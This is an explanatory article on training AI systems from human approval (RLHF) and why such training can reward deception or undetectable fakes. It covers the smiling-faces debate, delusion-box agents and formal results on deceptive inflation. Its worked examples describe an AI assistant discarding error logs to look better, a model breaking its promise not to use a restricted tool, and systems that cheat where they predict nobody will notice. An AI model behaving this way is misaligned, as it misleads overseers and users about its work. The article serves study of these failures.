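# Approval-based AI objectives and the problem of deception and undetectable substitution

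## What it means to tie an AI's behaviour to human approval

An approval-based objective is a goal or training signal for an AI system that depends on what a person approves of, would approve of, or is predicted to approve of. The person whose approval counts is called the judge, and a learned model of a person can also fill this role. Companies have trained the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude partly on such approval. A 2001 proposal to train machines on people's smiling faces rested on a similar idea. A long-standing objection to these schemes is that a judge can base his approval only on the information that reaches him, so a system may do just as well by deceiving him or by replacing what he wanted with a fake he cannot detect.

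### Why designers use approval

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever brought more reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but many tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A designer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function would often produce behaviour that satisfies it without doing what the designer wanted. Yet almost anyone can judge whether an egg has been scrambled properly. The paper's method is for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to specify or even demonstrate it. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

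In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer may be as hard as answering the question, but that asking for an explanation can make evaluation easier again, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write. Where this assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. The judge need not know which steps led to a good result, because the training algorithm identifies them.

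This leaves the method open, which allows both inventive solutions and unwanted ones. Leike and colleagues discuss Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game, alongside systems that exploit a bug in their simulator. In both cases the machine found something its designers had not thought of.

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Three processes run side by side:

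- The system acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted reward.
- People compare pairs of samples of its behaviour (film clips of one to two seconds, in the 2017 experiments) and say which is better.
- A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those verdicts, and its predictions serve as the reward in the first process.

The reward model is there because people are slow. Training can take thousands of hours of experience, and the judges in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of it. A formula links the predicted rewards to the verdicts. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, then

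P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices. For a language model, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips.

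One way this can fail is that the reward model mispredicts the human judge's ratings. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) report that language models trained with RLHF frequently produce text that the reward model scores very high but human raters score badly. Collecting new human comparisons helps, and Christiano and colleagues report that gathering feedback throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

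But the judge can also be wrong about what happened. Ngo and colleagues recount an early case in which human feedback was meant to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be grasping the ball. The judges rewarded this behaviour, and a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it too.

### The same-evidence argument

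A human judge's approval depends on evidence, meaning what the judge can observe of an action and its outcome, rather than on what really happened. If a real outcome and a fake one give the judge the same evidence, they get the same approval. A system scored on approval therefore gets no higher score for the real outcome, and it will favour the fake if that is easier to produce.

In the 2017 method, the reward is a function of an observation and an action, but not of the state of the world behind the observation. Christiano and colleagues note that a more general version could use the whole history of observations. This would give the judge more evidence, but the reward would still depend only on that evidence. Because the reward also takes the action as an input, two actions that lead to the same observation could earn different scores if the judge saw and understood the actions themselves.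 Some later proposals start from this possibility.

Suspicion does not solve the judge's problem. If he learns that half of all such results are fakes and halves his approval, he lowers it equally for real and fake results, so the system still has no incentive to deliver a real one.

Deception means winning approval by giving the judge a false belief. Undetectable substitution means delivering a different outcome from the one wanted while leaving the judge's evidence unchanged. A substitution will usually deceive as well, but plenty of deception leaves traces that a check could find. A small calculation shows how much this difference matters.

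In a simple example, a robot's job is to fill the cavity of a house wall with insulation and plaster over it. The robot can fake the job by applying the same plaster over an empty cavity. It gains 10 points for the owner's approval, loses 4 for doing the real job and loses 1 for faking it. The owner detects a fake with probability p, in which case the robot gets no points for approval and loses a further 10.

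| What happens | Approval | Cost | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real job | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Fake, undetected (probability 1 − p) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Fake, detected (probability p) | 0 | 1 | 10 | −11 |

The fake's average payoff is 9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p. The fake is the better choice when this exceeds 6, which happens when p is below 0.15. In general, the threshold for p is the saving in cost divided by the sum of approval and penalty, here 3/20. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, to 0.05 for a penalty of 50 and to 0.01 for a penalty of 290.

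When p = 0, the penalty drops out of the sum, so the fake yields 9 and the real job yields 6. A larger reward for approved work doesn't change that gap, because both receive it. More inspections and larger penalties can discourage ordinary deception but not undetectable substitution. To prevent substitution, a designer has to change what the judge can observe, make the real job take less effort than the fake, or score the system on something other than evidence of the result.

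The numbers are only illustrative, and "cost" in training mostly means how hard a behaviour is to find and carry out. Honest behaviour is sometimes easier. For example, convincingly faking a scrambled egg probably takes more work than scrambling one, so the objection has no force there. It applies when the real task is hard and there is little evidence to judge the result by.

Training against the fakes that judges catch removes those above the threshold and leaves those below it. Ngo and colleagues expect this to make supervision harder as systems improve, because people will struggle to tell a better-behaved system from one that has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

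### Approval as a signal and approval as a goal

So far the robot has looked like a bookkeeper, weighing approval against cost. A trained system need not do anything of the kind. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward acts on a system without thereby becoming what the system is after. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment concern trash, so the update strengthens those. Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates and still have no motive to seize it. (Seizing it would be wireheading: raising the measure of success directly instead of achieving what it was meant to measure.)

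Turner also argues that selecting systems for high reward does not necessarily produce systems that pursue reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that pursue other things. His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether a system reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

Turner limits the claim to one family of training algorithms and says he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters a good deal now because a language model is trained on text about reward and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore already have thoughts about the grader for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

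As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a system that pursues the developers' aim behaves identically to one that pursues the grader's verdict, so observers can't tell them apart by their behaviour. This is the same-evidence problem, applied to the system's goal instead of its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

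The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The 87% was close to the rate before any documents were introduced, so the experiment's main effect was to make the late version more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

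This is good evidence that training can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the judge. It does not refute Turner, because breaking the promise got the task done, and his test requires the model to get reward without doing the task. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. The grader was also an automated process rather than a person.

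A system can cheat without any such beliefs. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), mentions a model that skips difficult software tests out of a narrow learned habit, with no reasoning about who scores it. The claw in front of the camera was presumably a habit of this kind. Where approval is only a signal, training can reinforce a fake only after it has occurred, and a designer may hope that good fakes are hard to find by chance. But a system that pursues approval can look for fakes it has never tried. Ngo and colleagues describe the dangerous version, a system that behaves as intended most of the time and cheats only where it predicts that nobody will notice, which in effect means estimating p.

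### Undetectable to whom, and when

"Undetectable" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

The empty cavity may be undetectable when the owner judges the work. He sees smooth plaster and approves, then learns from the first winter's heating bill that the insulation is missing. Penalizing the robot at that point can still work, but in training a late penalty often can't, because the approval has already changed the system. Waiting to judge until the consequences appear would help, but it is slow. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead and showing them to the judge before he gives his rating. It argues that immediate feedback measures what a person expects to come of an exchange, and that the AI system can influence that expectation during the exchange. According to its theoretical analysis, judging with hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

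Or the cavity may be undetectable only to this judge, since the owner cannot see through plaster but a surveyor with a thermal camera can. The remedy then is a better judge, or help for the current one. Leike and colleagues suggest training assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable system, and repeating the step as tasks grow harder. But people train the assistants on approval too, and an assistant that has learned to sound convincing will pass its errors into the evaluation of the next system.

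A few substitutions may be impossible for anyone ever to detect. For example, a machine asked to draw one name at random from a list of applicants might take the first name and leave no trace of how it chose. Any name is consistent with a random draw, so no later event or expert could expose the substitution, even though the applicants who lost were entitled to a random draw.

Much of the disagreement over approval-based objectives depends on which kind of approval a critic has in mind. It is much easier to show that a fake fools a tired rater in thirty seconds than to show that it would survive every possible inquiry, and only a fake that would survive every inquiry has a permanently zero probability of detection (p = 0).

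### Three forms of approval

The proposals also differ in when the judge gives approval and how much he knows at the time.

After-the-fact approval is approval that judges actually give once they have seen evidence of the result. Standard RLHF works this way. The same-evidence argument applies directly, because judges score the result based only on that evidence, and the system could have influenced both the result and the evidence.

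Advance approval is approval that the judge, as he is now, gives to an action or plan before anyone carries it out. The finished wall comes too late to affect the score, so the robot gains nothing by making it look better than it is. The owner approves of filling the cavity and disapproves of leaving it empty, provided he understands which the robot is about to do. But he now relies on a description of the plan, and a system that writes the description can slant it. He must also judge by foresight alone, a weakness that *RLHS* aims to fix. And a judge who had to approve each move before seeing its results would probably have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37.

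Idealised approval is the approval a judge would give if fully informed, or after long reflection. Proposals to build an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more use this kind of approval. A fully informed judge knows that the cavity is empty, so he can always tell the fake job from the real one, and the argument's premise fails. But nobody can collect his verdicts, so a working system has to predict them from what actual, partly informed people say and do. Those same people are the only ones available to check the predictions.

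## Hibbard's proposal to train machines on smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used one of his visualization columns in the magazine *Computer Graphics* to discuss how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a clever enough machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

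Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the trained recogniser permanently into a more powerful machine. Signs of happiness would reinforce that machine's behaviour, and signs of unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values.

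Hibbard's recogniser serves the same function as a reward model in RLHF. The judge is humanity at large, but people never rate anything. The machine reads their reactions instead, so this is loosely a form of after-the-fact approval.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers, but he did not discuss counterfeit happiness. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he modelled his machine on a mother, who values each child and attends most to the one in need. He also wanted the machine to have no values that served its own interest.

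### Mannequins and molecular smileys

The dispute began in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Hibbard had drafted a law for learning machines above a certain speed (he guessed 10¹⁵ operations a second). Human happiness would be their only initial value, and experts in human behaviour would train the software that recognised it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered the same day. He wrote that a pleasure drug would satisfy such a machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

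The drug at least leaves real people smiling, though only because the machine induced their mood, while the mannequins do away with people altogether. Any surviving human could see that the mannequins were fake, but that would no longer matter because the reinforcement depends on the recogniser's output.

Hibbard replied the next day that intelligence consists of modelling the world and predicting the long-term effects of one's behaviour. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn to associate happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleases him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

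Hibbard has a reason to reject a recording of his wife's happy voice, because he cares about her and listens to her voice to learn how she is. A machine that gets its reinforcement from the voice has no such reason. With a good model of the world, it could learn that tape recorders also produce happy voices. Hibbard also complained that the argument would apply to any value based on something measurable. He meant this as a reason to dismiss the argument, but it may equally be true that the problem affects all such values.

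In a draft book chapter three years later, Yudkowsky used the 2001 column as an example of failure. If a superintelligence ran on such a recogniser, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard had already written in an email that June that by the time a superintelligence could be built, recognisers would be more accurate than people and would "certainly not be fooled".

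Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from tiny molecular smiley faces, but he argued that it might not classify them as its designers hoped, because many rules fit the same labelled examples. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, he supposes for the sake of argument that Hibbard has given the machine a perfect concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

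This version answers the charge of contradiction, because a machine can understand that a smile is not happiness and still produce smiles if it scores outcomes by smiles. Turner's argument that reward need not become a system's goal does little to reduce the concern here, because Hibbard wanted the machine to use predicted happiness as a value when choosing what to do.

A reader commenting under the essay takes the point further. If value grows with the number of smiles, the programmers' own smiles add very little, and the machine's main reason to behave well early on is to trick them. In a hypothetical case, a thousand programmers who each smile 100 times a day for 30 years produce about 1.1 billion smiles. If the machine could one day make a quintillion (10¹⁸) fakes, a plan that raised its chance of doing so by two in a billion would be worth more than all the real smiles. Under this scoring,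 the machine would deceive people first and replace their smiles with fakes later.

### Would a recogniser that keeps learning solve the problem?

By 2006 Hibbard had changed the design. His paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reinforcement is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to act in the world, and its reinforcement is human happiness as recognised by the first. People could therefore keep correcting the first set.

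In his second email of June 2006, Hibbard disowned the permanently fixed recogniser and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design. It would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and would keep relearning as people changed. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness by averaging or something similar, so that it gained nothing by adding people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run, and how people affect one another.

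Continued correction helps against crude errors, as Christiano and colleagues later found. If a machine early in its training mistook a mannequin for a happy person, someone would notice and correct it.

Yudkowsky doubted that the corrections would come in time. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, people's frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. If eight billion people frowned and a quintillion fakes smiled, the fakes would outnumber the people by 125 million to one. Averaging would not help if the machine counted the fakes as people, because they would make up almost all of the average. Unhappiness would have to be weighted more than 125 million times as heavily as happiness to change the result. Hibbard's other safeguards all depend on the machine correctly identifying who is a person.

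The 2004 design is weak here because the recogniser is trained on agreement from whoever it already counts as human. If it counts mannequins as human, their supposed agreement will also shape what it learns to recognise as happiness.

Yudkowsky's own example against the new design, a mass of molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", skips a step. In Hibbard's scheme, agreement trains only the recogniser, so a chirp does not directly reward the processes that control behaviour. They are rewarded if chirping, or pressure on real people, changes the recogniser so that it counts something easy to produce as happiness. A machine that understood its own recogniser could find this route, so separating the recogniser's training from the control of behaviour makes the substitution harder but still possible.

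Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were reinforced for agreeing with them. He may well have been right about what such a machine would learn. But the machine can observe human consensus only through signals of agreement, which it can also produce or influence. His reply therefore works for a machine that misclassifies smileys out of ignorance, but not for one that can manufacture its own evidence. Hibbard himself thought it impossible to prove that a machine would stay friendly permanently, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

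### The delusion box

The same problem arises even when no people are involved. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs. They modelled the agent on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power, and compared four versions with different aims.

The reinforcement-learning version of the agent uses the delusion box. According to LessWrong's *delusion box* entry, its utility depends only on its inputs, so it will replace them with whatever input signals the greatest reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. Ring and Orseau found that under reasonable circumstances it then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive, because it already receives the maximum reward at every moment and only has to keep its own code intact.

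An agent whose goal is a particular observation can write that observation for itself. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly can feed itself a constant signal, which is very easy to predict. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected, because it gains by learning about its environment and learns nothing from inputs it creates itself.

Hibbard's answer, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), was to compute utility from the state of a modelled environment instead of from the agent's inputs. The agent infers this model from everything it has done and observed.

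The robot that insulates walls shows the difference. Suppose it scores its own work through a camera, and can either fill the cavity or tape a photograph of a full cavity over the lens. As before, a full cavity is worth 10 points and filling it subtracts 4, while taping up the photograph subtracts only 1.

| Action | Score from the camera image | Score from the modelled wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the cavity | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
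| Tape a photograph over the lens | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The robot's model includes the tape, because taping is one of its own actions. It therefore predicts an empty cavity behind a reassuring picture, and the plan scores badly. Erasing the memory of the tape afterwards wouldn't help, because the robot evaluates the whole plan beforehand, using the model it has then. Hibbard argued that, under some usual assumptions, such an agent would similarly not choose to modify its utility function, because it would judge the change by the function it already has.

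The method needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He adds that agents with models this poor will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. The designer also has to specify what the utility function should look for in a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard concedes that this builds in assumptions about the environment, so the approach will not work in every environment, but he expects it to work for machines designed to act in the physical world.

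### Scoring the future by the values of people now

A cavity is easy to describe, and human welfare is not. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot adequately state their values as rules, so a machine should learn them statistically. The design then works in four steps:

1. The system learns a model of the world, including the people in it.
2. It learns from people's behaviour what they value.
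3. For each course of action, it uses the model to predict the future that would follow.
4. It scores that future by the values of present people, as it simulates them in the model, and picks the course with the best combined score.

Hibbard includes the word "present" in the last step to deal with the pleasure drug. Suppose people today would rate a future in which everyone is drugged 1 out of 10 and an ordinary prosperous future 7, while the drugged people would rate their own lives 10. A system that used the ratings of each future's inhabitants would hand out the drug if the prosperous people rated their lives below 10, but a system that used the ratings of people as they are now would not. Hibbard's utility function therefore takes the time of the judgment as a separate input from the time of the outcome. He calls the failure this prevents "corrupting the reward generator".

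This design is much better than the 2001 machine's, because a world of mannequins or wired faces scores only as highly as present people value it. The simulated judge can also consider the predicted outcome itself, not just evidence of it. However, holding to present values also preserves present mistakes. In 2003 Hibbard had counted it as a merit that a machine's values would evolve along with people's, and the book takes up adaptation to an evolving humanity as a further problem.

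The second step is still vulnerable. Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied a related design in which reward is only evidence about the true utility function. On this view, a smile is evidence of what someone values, and the agent's goal is not to accumulate such evidence. An agent might still seek out misleading evidence, so Everitt and Hutter restrict its actions with a condition on its beliefs. This condition removes the incentive to wirehead without requiring the designer to list which actions count as wireheading.

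In both designs, the machine can learn people's values only from what they do and say. A shop assistant who smiles at customers all day because her job requires it may leave much the same record as one who enjoys the work. The owner of the insulated house has only ever nodded at smooth plaster, so he could want either warm rooms or smooth walls. If the system simulates a man who wants smooth walls, it can correctly predict that the cavity will be empty, show the simulated man the whole truth about it, and still get his approval.

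## A judge who sees only part of what happened

When a homeowner approves a robot's work after seeing only smooth plaster, his approval rewards an empty wall cavity as much as a full one, and it doesn't show the robot's trainer which he wanted. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized both problems. They studied what RLHF teaches a system under partial observability, meaning that the judge sees only part of what the system did. This is already common. For example, a user may rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read.

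### The setting

The world passes through a sequence of states, s = s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each state has a true reward, which expresses what the judge cares about, and the rewards along a sequence add up to its return, G(s). The system sees the states, but the judge sees only a sequence of observations, o = O(s). Different states can produce the same observation.

From these observations the judge forms a belief, B(s | o), which is a probability for each sequence of states that might lie behind what he saw. He values what he saw at the return he expects:

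V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all sequences s.

For example, if a full cavity is worth 10 and an empty one 0, and he is 80% sure that smooth plaster covers a full cavity, he values smooth plaster at 8. When he compares two observed sequences, he chooses according to

P(judge prefers o to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])).

β measures how reliably the judge picks the option he thinks is better. With β = 1, this is the formula usually used to fit reward models to people's choices, except that it uses the return the judge expects instead of the actual return.

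Standard RLHF ignores this difference. It assigns a return to each sequence as if the judge had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return, G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), up to an additive constant. Training then favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, even though the judge would want the one with the highest average true return, J.

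These assumptions favor RLHF. Real people do not compute expected returns or make errors that follow a neat formula, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The judge's overestimation error for a sequence, E⁺, is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. His underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for the policy. Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one:

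- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It makes things look better than they are, and it scores better in the judge's eyes.
- Overjustification means that the trained policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the judge's low opinion of its work, but at a cost to what he really wants.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained both to Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using examples from his childhood. A boy who has to clean the house but wants to play outside can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification because the detour wastes time and his parents are trying to watch television.

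Neither definition requires the system to intend anything or to understand the judge. Emmons said the team deliberately avoided claims about the system's internal reasoning. If a system learns by trial and error to behave in a way that inflates the judge's belief and earns a better rating, that counts as deceptive inflation. The comparison with an optimal policy keeps the definition from being too broad. For example, a robot that doesn't read the phone book aloud leaves its owner less informed than he could be, but an optimal robot wouldn't read it to him either.

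The main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same state always looks the same to the judge. It also assumes that training has found a policy that maximises J_obs. If this policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy used for comparison does not maximise J_obs, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors can be above zero for any sequence, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

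Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J.

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ equals this difference, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong here, but it doesn't predict how often they occur or how much harm they do. A misled judge also doesn't always end up worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the trained policy looks better than it is but is still the best available. The policy in another example is a poor choice even though it looks worse than it is.

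### How hiding an error becomes the best policy

In the paper's main example, the judge reads only the log of an AI assistant's work. The assistant installs Nvidia drivers, which let a computer use its graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can use normal logging or add a command that discards error messages.

Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another r points because the judge dislikes concealment. Suppose r = 1 and CUDA installs half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing them and that it tried CUDA and hid the failure.

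| After the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant stops | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA succeeds | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error discarded | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

The first and last rows have the same log, so they have the same apparent return, halfway between 1 and −5. The averages for the three policies follow from the table:

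| Policy | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, log normally | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

Normal logging would serve the judge best, but RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. The judge overestimates this policy by 1.5 points on average and does not overestimate normal logging, so this is deceptive inflation. The assistant never falsely reports that CUDA is installed. It gets a better rating just by hiding the errors, because the judge rates a doubtful log at −2 and a visible failure at −4.

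If q is the judge's suspicion, meaning the probability he gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers, then a hidden failure looks like 1 − q(5 + r) to him. This is better than −4 whenever

q < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, hiding errors is therefore the assistant's better strategy until the judge is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The threshold falls to 50% if r = 5 and to 10% if r = 45. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated judge, and the assistant switched to normal logging at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

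Suspicion works here, although it did not help the owner of the insulated wall, because the assistant can instead log normally, and the judge can see clearly when it does. Normal logging never produces the doubtful log, so a judge who marks that log down penalises hiding without penalising open attempts.

But the judge also penalises stopping, which is sometimes the right choice. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is truly worth 1, and an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But stopping looks like −4.4 to the judge and hiding looks like −2.9, so RLHF selects the open attempt. This is called overjustification: the assistant tries an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that it isn't hiding one.

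A more trusting judge would not solve this. If he were less than 83% suspicious, RLHF would select hiding instead. RLHF never selects stopping, however suspicious he is, because when an assistant that discards errors fails, its log is the same as if it had stopped, and when it succeeds, its log is much better. So when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF never selects the truly optimal policy, which is to stop.

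In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then may install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging now reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message, just as skipping it would. The assistant can switch on verbose logging, which shows that the installation succeeded but clutters the log. Installing NumPy successfully earns 5 points, or 4 if the log is cluttered, and a failed attempt loses 1. If success and failure are equally likely, a quiet attempt is worth 2 points more on average than skipping NumPy, and a verbose attempt is worth 1.5 more.

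RLHF never selects the quiet attempt, because skipping the installation always produces the silent log, while a quiet attempt sometimes produces an error message. If the judge is more than 30% confident that silence means success, the assistant skips the installation and still gets credit for installing NumPy. If he is less confident, the assistant installs NumPy with verbose logging, which clutters the log.

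Overjustification is usually the milder failure. Filan said he rather liked the idea of a robot that works to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution rather than a new danger. The tax can still be large. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting with his adviser proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

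### Modelling what the judge believes

Standard RLHF fails in these examples because it treats the judge's guess about what happened as fact. If developers knew the judge's beliefs exactly and built them into the training, they could look for a return function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the same choices, but they would often find more than one.

Two return functions lead to the same choices if the difference between them averages out to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, developers can therefore establish only that the judge's return function is one of those that can be written as

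G + G′ + c, where Σ B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0 for every o.

Here G is the true return function, and G′ must be the return function of some assignment of rewards to states. The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's score by the same amount. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. If the only possible G′ is zero, the judge's feedback determines the true return function up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

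In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so the judge's choices determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. If he thinks them equally likely, his choices are as consistent with values of 100 for success with errors discarded and −80 for success with normal logging as they are with the true values of 10 for each. A system that learned the wrong pair would always discard errors, and further comparisons of the same kind could not correct it.

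The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The silent log could mean that the assistant skipped NumPy or installed it quietly, but the value of skipping can be worked out from other logs, which the judge interprets correctly. If he is 90% confident that silence means success, he will value the silent log at 4.5 points more than skipping. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of NumPy. A training method that is given his 90% confidence can recover this value and train the assistant to install NumPy quietly.

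Lang and colleagues tried this method in two versions of each example. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, while the method that accounted for the judge's beliefs chose the right one in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory did not predict the outcome. The results show that the correction can work in principle, but the judge was simulated and the researchers wrote his beliefs.

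Developers would know real people's beliefs only roughly. A further theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return function. If ambiguity remains, modelling the beliefs can make the outcome worse. In one case in the paper, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

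### Beliefs about features

Nobody actually holds a probability for every sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or whether it contains a security flaw. The true return and the judge's rating then differ only in whose account of the features they use:

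- True return = Σ (actual strength of a feature) × (how much the judge likes it).
- Rating = Σ (strength the judge believes it has) × (how much the judge likes it).

The judge approved of what the simulated claw did because he wrongly believed the claw had grasped the ball. Developers who know this can conclude that he approves of grasping, and reward actual grasping from then on.

The house owner's ratings are harder to interpret. If he believes every smooth wall is also full, his ratings of smooth walls show only how much he likes the two features together. To separate them, developers would have to show him something like a wall with rough plaster that he believes is full.

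Lang and Forré turn this into a general condition. Feedback identifies the true return function if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of the feature combinations the judge believed he was seeing. The judge need not have been right about any particular case.

In one example, a person evaluates computer code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. He sees four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since he doesn't believe any of them has a security flaw, his ratings would be the same whether he hated or loved such flaws. A return function that rewards security flaws therefore fits his feedback perfectly.

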